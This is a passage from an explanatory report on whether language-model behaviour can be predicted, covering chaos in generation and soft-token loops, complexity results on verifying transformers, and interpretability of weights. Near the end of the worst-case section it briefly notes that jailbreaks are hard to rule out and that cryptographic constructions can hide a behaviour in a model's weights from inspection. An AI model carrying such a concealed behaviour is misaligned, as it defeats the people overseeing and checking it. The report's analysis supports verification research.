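The smooth exponential growth in the formula above fitted the distances poorly, and Jaca and colleagues concluded that discrete tokens prevent a reliable estimate of the largest Lyapunov exponent. They counted the tokens before the first difference instead. They also report an exponent of 0.993, but it describes how the disturbance in the middle layers depends on its initial size. A value of 1 means that doubling the disturbance doubles its effect, which is true of any smooth function when the changes are small enough. They couldn't test much smaller disturbances, because FP16 numbers just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart and rounding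 noise would have hidden the disturbance.

Another of their experiments tested how the disturbance spreads by limiting attention, the only mechanism that passes information between tokens, to the most recent tokens. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never diverged. With very short windows, they diverged almost at once. With medium windows, they often stayed identical permanently, because they generated enough identical tokens to push the disturbed prompt out of the window. With long windows, the prompt stayed in the window and the runs diverged after a delay.

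This suggests that the disturbance stays in the prompt rather than growing from token to token. Each new token is another chance for it to change the model's choice between nearly tied candidates. Chu and colleagues saw something similar with rounding differences, which stayed about the same size until two runs first chose different tokens.

### How the layers amplify and damp differences

Jaca and colleagues calculated Jacobians to find out which parts of the network stretch differences. The Jacobian of a function is a table that shows how much a slight change in each input affects each output. Its norm is the largest factor by which the function can stretch a small change.

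The norm was above 1 for both the feed-forward networks and attention in every layer. Outside the first few layers, the feed-forward networks also stretched changes in a random direction on average. Attention takes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens. Averaging alone can't enlarge a difference, but a disturbance also changes the weights, so the model attends to different tokens. This can have a large effect if those tokens carry very different information.

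Normalization works against this. For example, it makes the lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) identical because they differ only in scale. If an earlier layer has made all the activations larger, normalization also shrinks the differences between runs by the same factor.

Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, studied this effect in models that apply one attention layer repeatedly. They proved a limit on how much each step can stretch a difference, and the limit gets tighter as the activations entering the normalization get larger. On Sudoku puzzles, the accurate models all had normalization and exponents near zero, the largest being about 0.1. These models had no feed-forward layers, so their exponents can't be applied to chatbots.

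The abstract of *Chaos in reason* also states that residual connections, another name for skip connections, damp differences, but in the paper's analysis they carry every difference forward, including the part that normalization removes from the layer's input. They can still reduce the effect of a difference if the layers add large amounts that are the same in both runs, because the difference is then a smaller share of the total.

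Overall, disturbances in the 1.5B model grew in the first few layers, stayed level in the middle and shrank towards the end. Jaca and colleagues found the same pattern in the 3.8B-parameter Phi-4-mini-instruct.

### Feeding back an average instead of a word

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, removed the discrete choice of a token altogether. In the kettle example, Jones's loop would feed back a blend of all three words:

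soft token = 0.665 × stove + 0.245 × hob + 0.090 × table

Each word here stands for its embedding. A reasoning method called Soft Thinking also feeds back such averages, after dropping the less likely tokens.

The context in Jones's loop is a short fixed prompt followed by one soft token. Each step replaces that soft token with the next one, so the context never grows, and nothing is drawn at random. The whole state of the smallest model's loop is a list of 896 numbers. Jones varied the temperature and used steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations at one layer.

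The study covered fifteen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and OLMo-2 families, and examined Qwen2.5-0.5B most closely. At some settings the loop settled into a cycle. One cycle, produced by taking the most probable token at each step, repeated "is it is it" indefinitely. At other settings the loop switched irregularly between paragraphs that began "The question" and "The existence". Temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of 14 models, and steering produced it even in a 70B model.

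Jones called a setting chaotic if nearby runs separated at a rate above 0.001 per step and no cycle of up to 32 steps appeared. A setting can pass this test during a long irregular phase that later ends. In two samples of 192 settings each that had passed, 16 and 49 settled into a cycle within 100,000 steps.

In the 7B and 8B models without steering, the largest exponents ranged from 0.30 to 0.88 per step. At those rates, a difference of one in a million grows as large as the state in 15 to 50 steps.

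### Why near-ties matter

One step of the loop stretches a small difference by

derivative = (1 / T) × Σ × J

J is the Jacobian of the network, from the soft token to the final activations. Σ is the covariance of the token embeddings, a table that measures how widely the embeddings of the likely next tokens are spread. (This version applies to models like Qwen2.5-0.5B that use the same embeddings for input and output. Others need the covariance between the two sets.)

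The formula describes how a slight change in the soft token passes through the loop. J gives the resulting change in the final activations, which in turn changes the logits. Dividing by the temperature T scales that change up or down. The softmax then shifts probability between tokens, which moves the average embedding. The average moves furthest when several tokens are likely and their embeddings are far apart.

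With only two tokens, whose embeddings are a distance of 1 apart, Σ is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first token. Here is Σ / T for an exact tie and for a logit gap of 1:

| Temperature | Exact tie | Logit gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.0005 |

At a high temperature, the factor is always small, so differences shrink unless the network greatly enlarges them. At a low temperature, nearly all differences vanish when one token is clearly ahead, but they grow when the top tokens are nearly tied. In four long tests without steering, Jones found chaos only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9.

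Jones also proved that the loop must settle into a single fixed state if the temperature is high enough. But for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the proof applies only above a threshold of at least 2,700, more than a thousand times the highest temperature at which chaos appeared in those tests. That threshold is far too high to show where chaos stops.

Steering acted mostly through the competition between tokens. In chaotic settings, the step from final activations to soft token stretched differences about 13 times as much as it did in nearly unsteered settings at the same temperature, while the network's own contribution to the stretching hardly changed.

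### Two tests of prediction

Jones first tested whether the type of motion determines if rounding matters, running 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops of the smallest model twice and changing only how the requests were grouped into batches. The text differed between the two runs in 173 of the chaotic loops but only 7 of the periodic ones. A periodic loop that attracts nearby states shrinks a rounding difference, while a chaotic one enlarges it. The chaotic runs also separated at about the time expected from their exponents, although Jones made that comparison afterwards.

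These runs used 64-bit numbers, which are much more precise than the formats most chatbots use. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the two runs separated within one or two steps at almost every setting, including the periodic ones. Knowing whether a loop is chaotic is therefore much less useful in that format.

The second test was about timing. When the steering strength passes a certain threshold, a cycle can disappear. The loop still moves very slowly near where the cycle used to be, so it lingers there before it escapes. Close to the threshold, its position u along the slow direction changes with each round of the old cycle:

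new u = u + aε + bu²

Here ε is how far the setting is past the threshold. Jones calculated a and b from the network's derivatives rather than fitting them to the measured times. For the "is it" cycle at ε = 0.00001, the predicted and measured times to pass through the slow region were both 71 rounds. At ε = 0.0001, both were 14.

Jones then found four new thresholds and forecast 48 escape times before running the loops. Across two stages of 24 forecasts each, 42 came within one round of the measured time. The method that made these forecasts was secondary in the first stage, where it was right in all 24 cases and the primary method was right in 23. Jones made it the primary method for the second stage, where it was right in 18 cases. The six misses were all at the same threshold, and in each the loop escaped 3.1 to 5.2 percent sooner than predicted.

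This forecasts a language model's behaviour from its weights, but it covers only the length of a passage from a starting point Jones chose, near a threshold Jones had already located. When the loop ran freely, individual passages differed from the forecast by up to 71 percent. The slow passages also depended on feeding back the full average. When the loop fed back an average of eight sampled tokens instead, the mean length of those closest to the threshold fell from 120 steps to 7.8. With single sampled tokens, slow passages became rare.

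### What discrete tokens change

Ordinary generation removes most of the differences that drive Jones's loop. Suppose "stove" has a probability of 0.665 in one run and 0.664 in another. The loop would feed back two slightly different averages. A chatbot that picks "stove" both times feeds back exactly the same embedding, and a difference remains only in the stored results for earlier tokens. Random sampling also picks the same token in both runs if they use the same random numbers, unless the draw falls very close to the boundary between two tokens. Jones acknowledges that ordinary sampled generation with a growing context "is a different system" from the loop.

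Small changes can also vanish or cause sudden jumps within a single forward pass. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, changed embeddings in extremely small steps in Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, using FP32. Most steps had no effect on the final activations because rounding absorbed them, but a few caused sudden jumps. Larger changes outweighed the rounding and had a more regular effect.

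Islam and colleagues also altered the embeddings of "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens were almost tied, then tried a fine grid of further changes, none larger than 0.00000001 in either direction. About 16 percent of neighbouring grid points had different top tokens. Near a tie, there is no clean boundary that would help someone predict the token without doing the exact arithmetic. They call this chaos, but they measured single forward passes, not a loop that runs for many steps.

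Once two runs have chosen different tokens, the difference is permanent, because ordinary generation never goes back to rewrite a token. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) changed one token in texts from three small models and let the models continue. The difference persisted in all 96 trials. That isn't enough to show chaos, since a program that only copied its input would preserve the change too.

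Vera Zúñiga's main finding is that an artificial loop can produce effects that look like properties of the language model. In this experiment, a model repeatedly replaced each token in a ring based on its neighbours, and an exponent measured how fast a change to one token spread. The ring showed a sharp transition at a temperature that Zúñiga measured to three decimal places. For four months Zúñiga took the transition for a property of language models, but it came from the set-up. At low temperatures one model filled most of the ring with line breaks, and adding one start-of-text token to its input cut their share from 74 to 24 percent. The exponent also varied far more with the ring's settings than between ten different models.

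Vera Zúñiga therefore recommends changing the loop and the model separately to see which one a measurement depends on. Jones's results partly pass this test. Chaos appeared in all three model families and with all 19 prompts that Jones tried on the smallest model. But the settings that produced it changed. Those for the other 18 prompts overlapped with those for the original prompt by only 1 to 37 percent, so a map of the chaotic settings for one prompt is a poor guide to those for another.

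Jones also checked whether chaos in the loop affects finished answers. On school maths problems, a different batch layout changed 21 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers with Soft Thinking and 2.3 percent with ordinary greedy reasoning. However, the model got at most 30 percent right with Soft Thinking, compared with 89 percent with greedy reasoning. When the Soft Thinking procedure fed back only the most probable token, changing the batch layout still changed 17.6 percent of answers, so the averages may not be the cause.

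The difference between Soft Thinking and ordinary sampling was smaller in three reasoning models that did better on these problems. The layout changed 15 to 29 percent of their answers with Soft Thinking and 10 to 22 percent with ordinary sampling. Nearly all the changes came from problems where the model hit a length limit. When it finished within the limits both times, 3 of 480 answers changed with Soft Thinking and none of 477 with ordinary sampling.

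### What "chaotic" can mean for a chatbot

A chatbot can be called chaotic in the loose sense that a tiny disturbance can lead to a completely different text. Chaos in the technical sense requires arbitrarily small differences to grow exponentially, and the evidence for that growth comes from loops that feed back continuous values. Extra numerical precision does much more to make replies reproducible when a system is chaotic only in the loose sense.

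In a chaotic loop with an exponent of 0.3, making the initial disturbance eight times smaller delays the separation by only about seven steps. In ordinary text, a smaller disturbance can change which token is chosen in fewer near-ties. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, FP16 had an eighth of BF16's rounding noise and about a seventh of its token flips. If flips are spread fairly evenly, two runs should stay identical for about seven times as long.

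"Chaotic" also doesn't mean random or wrong. When Jones kept the calculations in the same layout, all 448 loops tested, including the chaotic ones, gave identical results when run twice. In another test, where Qwen2.5-7B multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers in the ordinary way, it was 7.1 points less accurate on prompts whose loop was chaotic, but the gap disappeared after Jones accounted for problem difficulty. Jones tested no safety property, and writes that instability "is neither misalignment nor evidence of it".

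A chaotic state can produce perfectly regular text. On one line of settings, Jones found 182 chaotic loops. In 65 of them, the most probable tokens repeated exactly for all 2,000 measured steps while the probabilities behind them kept changing. A reader could have predicted every word of that text without knowing the state.

Chaos doesn't rule out forecasting how often something happens, either. With the doubling rule, knowing the starting number to seven digits doesn't help predict where the number will be after 100 steps. But for almost every starting number, it will spend a tenth of its time between 0.3 and 0.4 in the long run.

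## What has been proved about predicting a network from its weights

Measurements of chaos describe how particular models respond to small disturbances. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem requires, gives results that apply to every possible method, including those nobody has thought of yet. These results depend heavily on exactly what someone wants to predict.

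### One input or every input

Predicting the output for one given input is easy in the theoretical sense, because anyone with the weights can run the model. Doubling the input's length at most roughly quadruples the work of a forward pass, since attention compares each token with the others.

It is much harder to find out whether any input produces a given behaviour. Every guarantee, such as a promise that a chatbot never reveals a customer's address, depends on this. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) treats it as the basic problem behind most formal checks of a model. For example, suppose a model should accept only texts in which a valid value follows every key. To check this, we look for a text that breaks the rule but that the model accepts.

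The obvious method is to try every input. Qwen2.5-0.5B scores 151,936 tokens at each step, so there are 151,936^n possible prompts of n tokens. The table assumes a tester can run a million prompts per second.

| Prompt length | Possible prompts | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 2.3 × 10^10 | 6.4 hours |
| 3 tokens | 3.5 × 10^15 | 111 years |
| 4 tokens | 5.3 × 10^20 | 17 million years |
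| 10 tokens | 6.6 × 10^51 | 2 × 10^38 years |

Trying every prompt would settle the matter in principle, but it is impossible in practice. There are nearly 10^52 prompts of ten tokens, the length of a short sentence, and the universe is only about 1.4 × 10^10 years old.

According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), the number of tests needed by someone who sees only inputs and outputs grows, in the worst case, in proportion to the number of possible inputs. If the tester skips even one prompt, the model may misbehave on it. Someone with the weights may be able to reason about many inputs at once, but there are limits to how much this helps.

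### From a logic puzzle to a network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) has an input that meets one set of linear conditions and leads to an output that meets another. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast general method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

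The proof starts from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that is known to be NP-complete. The puzzle has a number of statements, each either true or false, and a list of clauses. Each clause offers three options, and at least one of them must hold. Here is a puzzle with two clauses:

(A or B or C) and (not A or not B or C)

To turn this into a network, make A, B and C the inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace "not A" with 1 − A. For each clause, let s be the sum of its three options, and have the network compute

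clause value = 1 − max(0, 1 − s)

A clause's value is 1 if at least one of its options holds and 0 if none does. The output y is the sum of the clause values. If only A is true, both clauses have s = 1, so y is 2 and the puzzle is solved. If A and B are true and C is false, the second clause has s = 0, so y is only 1.

A fast method for telling whether any input gives y = 2 would therefore seem to solve the puzzle. However, the network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. If every input is ½, each clause has s = 1.5 and counts as satisfied, even in a puzzle that has no solution. The network needs an extra output for each input x, to rule out such values:

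z = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

This is zero if x is 0 or 1 and nonzero otherwise (at ½, it is −½). The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input gives y = 2 and makes every z zero. The same construction works for a puzzle of any size, and the network's size grows only in proportion to the puzzle's.

The formula for z comes from Sälzer and Lange's *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). They found that the original formula, used by Katz and colleagues, didn't work. Its result was supposed to stay between 0 and a tiny number ε only when x was close to 0 or 1, but it stays in that range for every x from 0 to 1.

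Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which has to show that solutions are easy to check. A suitable input might have too many digits to write down in a reasonable time, so they instead used the pattern of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once this pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard methods quickly find a suitable input or show that none exists for that pattern. A computer can check all of the roughly one million patterns in a network with 20 ReLUs, but a network with 300 has about 2 × 10^90, which is too many to check.

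The difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number stays below a fixed limit, the problem takes only polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. But checking a network for all inputs remains NP-hard even for networks that are easy to run, such as those with a single hidden layer and one output, or those whose weights take only three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number). An extended version of the paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), adds that the problem stays hard when ReLUs are the only activation function in the network.

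### Prompts and long texts

In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (September 2026), Yu, Liu and colleagues proved a similar result for prompts, which are text rather than numbers that can be varied freely. The problem is to decide, given a transformer, a query and a desired answer, whether putting some text before the query makes the model produce that answer. The text can be at most polynomially longer than the answer. With greedy decoding, this problem is NP-complete, even for a single query and answer. They proved the same for models that sample, where the text must make the desired answers likely enough.

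Because of this result, jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to break its rules, are generally harder to rule out than to demonstrate. A single run can prove that a jailbreak works, but there is no known general method for giving a short proof that a model has none, and most researchers think no such method exists.

The proof by Yu and colleagues also starts from 3-SAT and builds a new transformer for each puzzle. It therefore shows that no fast method works for every transformer, unless every NP problem can be solved quickly. It doesn't show that the problem is hard for any particular model in use.

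The problem gets harder when the input can have any length. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies unique-hard-attention transformers, a simplified kind in which each position takes information only from the position with the highest attention score. It proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most exponentially with the size of the problem. Unlike NP-complete problems, EXPSPACE-complete problems are known to have no polynomial-time method.

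The proof shows how a small network can accept only enormously long texts. For example, a transformer could accept only lists numbered from 0000 to 1111 in binary, starting with something like 0000a#0001b#0010a#. At each #, it attends to the previous # and checks that the number has gone up by one. With four binary digits, the list needs 16 entries. Each extra digit doubles the number of entries but adds only a little to the network.

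The transformer can also compare entries with the same number in successive lists, so each list can record one state of a computer's memory and the next list can record the state that follows. A list with 2^n entries can then act as a counter with 2^n digits, which takes 2^(2^n) steps to run through. With n = 10, the shortest accepted text has at least 2^1024 symbols, or about 10^308. That is too long to fit in the universe, so no one could find an accepted text by testing.

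Bergsträßer and colleagues also proved that deciding whether two such transformers accept the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete. A developer who compresses or updates a model would like to know this about the old and new versions. Their results hold when every number has a fixed number of bits, as on real hardware. But chatbots use softmax attention, which mixes information from many positions, and it is not yet known whether fixed-precision softmax transformers can be as compact.

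For softmax attention with more precise arithmetic, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no method can give the right answer for every transformer, however much time it has. The result holds with two attention layers but not with one. The transformers in the proof have no information about token order, so they can only count how often each token occurs.

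Counting is enough because no method can tell, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof of this in 1970. A transformer can check a proposed solution if the text encodes it as token counts. For the equation x² − 2y² − 1 = 0, the text "aaabb" stands for x = 3 and y = 2. With an end marker, the text has six tokens.

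The first attention layer averages over the text to compute the share of a's, which is 3/6. To square this, the network keeps the value 3/6 at each a, sets it to zero everywhere else, and averages again. The result is 3 × (3/6) / 6, or 9/36, which is x² divided by the square of the length. In the same way, it gets 4/36 for y² and 1/36 for the constant 1. It then computes 9/36 − 2 × 4/36 − 1/36 = 0 and accepts the text. This transformer accepts some text exactly when the equation has a solution. Equations of higher degree reduce to systems of quadratic ones, so two layers are enough.

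The problem, here and in the table, is to decide whether any input leads to a chosen output. The undecidability result requires inputs of unlimited length and numbers whose precision grows with that length. Without these conditions the problem is decidable, though it can still be extremely hard, as the table shows.

| Network | Conditions | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | inputs are real numbers | NP-complete | Sälzer and Lange |
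| Transformer with hard attention | inputs up to a given length | NP-complete | Sälzer and colleagues, 2024 |
| Transformer with a fixed number of bits | inputs of any length | decidable but NEXPTIME-hard, so no polynomial-time method | Sälzer and colleagues, 2024 |
| Unique-hard-attention transformer | inputs of any length | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Softmax transformer with two layers | inputs of any length, growing precision | undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues, 2025 |

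(For hard attention with a length limit, the problem is NP-complete if the size of the problem includes the limit itself. If it includes only the digits needed to write the limit down, it is NEXPTIME-complete.)

A real chatbot has a maximum context length and a fixed number format, so every question about its output on a single context is decidable. However, the method that always works is to try every context, and there are too many for this to be practical.

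### What a chain of thought adds

Each transformer in the table reads an input and gives one answer. A chatbot runs its network again for every token, and each run can read the tokens that earlier runs produced. This greatly changes what the whole process can compute.

A single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, however long the input is, so theorists compare it to a circuit of bounded depth, in which a signal passes through only a fixed number of gates (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*). Under common assumptions about numerical precision, everything that one forward pass can compute lies in a class called TC0, whose circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, plus gates that output the majority value of their inputs. TC0 is low in the hierarchy of complexity classes. It includes multiplication and sorting, but probably not tasks that require a long series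 of steps, each depending on the last.

A model that writes out a chain of thought can carry out such a series, because it stores each intermediate result as text and reads it back. With enough intermediate tokens, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, an idealized computer with an unlimited tape that can run any algorithm. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) traces this result to 2021 work by Pérez and colleagues. In their construction, each generated token records one step of the machine, including its new state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves along the tape.

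The early proofs that transformers are Turing-complete used hard attention. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) extended the result to softmax attention in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*. For texts in general, their proof requires the model to have information about the distance between tokens.

In these proofs, the researchers chose the weights to suit the purpose. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) showed that an existing trained model can also run any algorithm. The proof uses a Lag system, a simple computer that works on a string of symbols. At each step it reads the next two symbols, looks up the rule for that pair, adds one or two symbols to the end of the string, and moves forward one symbol. A Lag system with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules can run any algorithm.

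Lewandowski and colleagues used automated trial and error to find a system prompt that made Llama 4, an open-weight model from Meta, apply these rules. With the final prompt and greedy decoding, the model produced the right output for all 1,857 rules. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, had earlier done the same with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2,027 rules.

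The proof needs only these 1,857 tests because the model's input is never more than the prompt and two symbols. Ordinary software stores the growing string and moves the reading window along it. The result also assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input, so one changed token on a busy server could ruin a long calculation.

Lewandowski and colleagues got even untrained networks with random weights to apply all the rules, by training a separate encoder and decoder to translate the symbols. Universality is therefore easy to achieve and is little evidence of how capable or erratic a model is, but it does limit prediction. In the Llama 4 experiment, a table of 1,857 lines shows exactly what the model will do at every step, yet there is no general way to tell what the process will eventually do.

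The reason is the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If someone had a program that always predicted this correctly, they could write a second program that gives its own code to the predictor, then runs forever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if the prediction is "runs forever". The prediction would be wrong either way, so no such predictor can exist.

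If a language model can run any program given enough text, no method can tell, for every starting text, whether the model will ever finish or ever write a particular word. Predicting the output for one input is therefore easy only if the reply has a maximum length, as it does in chat products. If the limit is 100,000 tokens, for example, a developer who knows the sampling noise can find the output by running the model to the end.

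### Shortcuts

For a reply of limited length, the remaining question is whether anyone can learn the result with much less work than running the model. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram developed the idea of computational irreducibility in the 1980s and made it central to the 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*. Wolfram's thesis is that we can learn the outcome of many processes only by going through every step or doing an equal amount of work.

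A chaotic system can still have a shortcut. The doubling rule is chaotic, but anyone who knows the exact starting number x can calculate step n directly by taking the fractional part of 2^n × x. For x = 0.3 and n = 20, this is the fractional part of 314,572.8, or 0.8.

Proofs support some of Wolfram's thesis. The halting problem shows that no shortcut works for every program. The time hierarchy theorem shows that some problems can be solved in a given amount of time but not in substantially less, so some computations have no large shortcut.

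The claim that most complex-looking processes are irreducible is still a conjecture, and nobody has proved that any trained language model is irreducible. Such a proof is hard to imagine for a single model with a limited context, because the theorems concern how the required computation grows as inputs get longer without limit. There may also be a shortcut for predicting the rough outcome but not its details. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found in 2004 that some simple systems become predictable when described more coarsely. If the same holds for a chatbot, someone might be able to predict a refusal with little computation, even if predicting its exact wording required a full run of the model.

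### Worst cases and trained networks

The most common reply to the hardness results is that they concern the worst case. The proof for ReLU networks builds a network for each logic puzzle, and training may never produce networks like these. Trained networks may have structure that makes typical questions about them tractable. For random networks, researchers have estimated average outputs from the weights with less computation than sampling requires.

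Katz and colleagues made this point in the same paper as their hardness proof. They tested their method on 45 networks from a prototype system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had 300 ReLUs, which gives about 2 × 10^90 on-off patterns, too many to check one by one. Their algorithm starts without fixing a pattern, looks for an input that meets the conditions, corrects violations as it goes, and splits the problem into two cases only when it has to. Many ReLUs turned out not to matter. The algorithm proved, for example, that a network always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away.

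These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and their inputs are a few sensor readings. Bergsträßer and colleagues write that tools for such networks have improved a great deal over the past decade, but that transformers "remain largely out of reach". The successes so far have been with very small transformers. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) describes transformers that can be converted into Python programs, trained on tasks such as sorting, reversing a sequence and matching brackets. A solver, or a program that tries every possibility, then checks a model on all inputs of a fixed length. If the solver runs out of time, the check is inconclusive.

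Developers could also design models to be easier to check. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes this approach, but only for narrow claims about small circuits inside a model, such as the claim that a circuit makes the same decisions as a simple written rule. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* warns against a cruder method, which limits how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. Training a whole network under such a limit lowers its accuracy and gives only weak guarantees.

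Even a fast solver would need an exact definition of the behaviour to look for. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a program that recognizes animals. To prove that it is correct, someone would have to define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could do that probably wouldn't need the network. "Never reveals this address" is easy to define if it means an exact string of characters, but "never gives harmful advice" is hard to define.

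It is an open question whether training produces networks that are this hard to check. The EXPSPACE proof depends on transformers that encode very large counters, and Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether models can learn such compact solutions. They suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode large counters, which may be easier to check.

The undecidability proof relies on multiplying counts, and the experiments in *The Counting Power of Transformers* give some evidence that training can produce something close to this ability. Small softmax transformers learned to judge whether the number of b's in a text was at most a given power of the number of a's. They were right at least 99 percent of the time on texts of up to 500 letters, and 94 to 97 percent of the time on texts of 501 to 1,000. But the proof needs exact results at every length, and these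 models were already less accurate on texts up to twice the length they had trained on.

A worst-case result can be about the worst network or about the worst input to a given network. Users who attack a chatbot can choose the input but not the weights, so the developer needs to know about the worst input to that network, which may or may not be hard to find. The worst network matters more when the developer doesn't trust whoever trained the model, because cryptographic constructions can hide a behaviour in the weights from any efficient inspection.

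## Attempts to predict behaviour from weights and internal activity

Despite the hardness results, a developer may be able to predict a particular trained model's behaviour by studying its weights or by reading its activations while it runs. Both approaches belong to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Anthropic publishes its work in this field on a website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where it writes of modern language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

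An explanation can fit the cases it came from and still not help predict new ones. Researchers call an explanation simulatable if it lets someone predict what the network will do on other inputs. Forecasting requires this kind of explanation, and several recent studies measure simulatability.

### Why weights are hard to read

If the weights fix what a network does, a second network might be trained to turn them directly into an explanation. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, takes this idea seriously but acknowledges that it may be naive.

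One problem is that a single weight means very little by itself. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and produces one activation, and a weight sets how strongly one neuron affects another. The result of that effect depends on what both neurons compute, which depends on thousands of other weights. Even the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. A layer of 64 neurons can be ordered in about 10^89 ways.

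Neurons often have no single meaning either, because a network can represent more features than it has neurons. This is called superposition. A feature is anything about the input that the network keeps track of. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features by these activations:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 0 |
| Computer code | −0.5 | 0.87 |
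| Dates | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later neuron can detect French by applying a ReLU to neuron 1's activation, which gives 1 for French and 0 for code or dates. If French and code appear together, their activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the detector gives 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together. But neuron 1 responds to French, code and dates, so no simple label describes it or the weights attached to it.

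The effect of a component also depends on the input. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system that found an example in Pythia-1B, a small open model. The system switched off an attention head, one of several units that work side by side in an attention layer. It then tested the model on questions about what people with false beliefs think, such as James, who thinks the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles. Accuracy on these questions fell from 86 to 34 percent. Perplexity on general text, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 7.96 to 8.05, so a test on general text alone would not have revealed how much the head mattered for the false-belief questions.

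### Explaining single weights

Weights may be easier to explain in a model where few of them are nonzero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) compares two ordinary, dense models with two sparse ones, in which training had forced about 98 or 99 percent of the weights to zero.

For each nonzero weight in their sample, they set it to zero, ran the model on a body of text and recorded where its predictions changed most. They then gave those passages to another language model, which wrote 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. Each rule was a short Python function, such as one that picks out words after a quotation mark. To score a rule, they used

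score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

Recovery is the share of the damage from removing a weight that disappears when the weight is restored only where the rule applies. Inverse is the share that disappears when the weight is restored everywhere else instead. Suppose that removing a weight raises the model's error by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies reduces that rise to 0.002, recovery is 0.8. If restoring it everywhere else reduces the rise to 0.009, inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 minus inverse, which is 0.8 in this example. A rule passed if it scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text.

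The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights with a passing rule. The last column is the strictest, because a weight counts only if its average score on ten new samples of text is reliably high.

| Model | Text the rule came from | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
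| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

In Pythia-70m, nearly all the apparent explanations failed the strictest test. The sparse models did much better, especially for the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter of which had a reliable rule. One of these weights mattered mainly around words about speech, such as "called" and "shouted".

These rules predict where a weight matters in new inputs, but not what the model will write there. Even perfect rules wouldn't explain how the weights act together. The models are also small, and forcing weights to zero makes them somewhat less capable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim see these models as useful for developing methods that could later work on ordinary models, once researchers have found more natural units than single weights.

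### Estimating average behaviour without running the network

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any input. The team, at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, does not look for an explanation that people can read.

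The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain stacks of layers with n neurons each and no attention. Every weight is a random number from a bell curve with variance 2/n. Each input is a list of n independent random numbers from a bell curve with variance 1. The task is to use one network's weights to estimate its average output over all possible inputs.

The usual method is sampling, or running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. Getting the error down to ε takes about 1/ε² runs, by the same square-root rule as for repeated runs of a prompt. Each run multiplies the activations by an n-by-n table of weights in every layer, so for a fixed number of layers the total computation is proportional to n²/ε².

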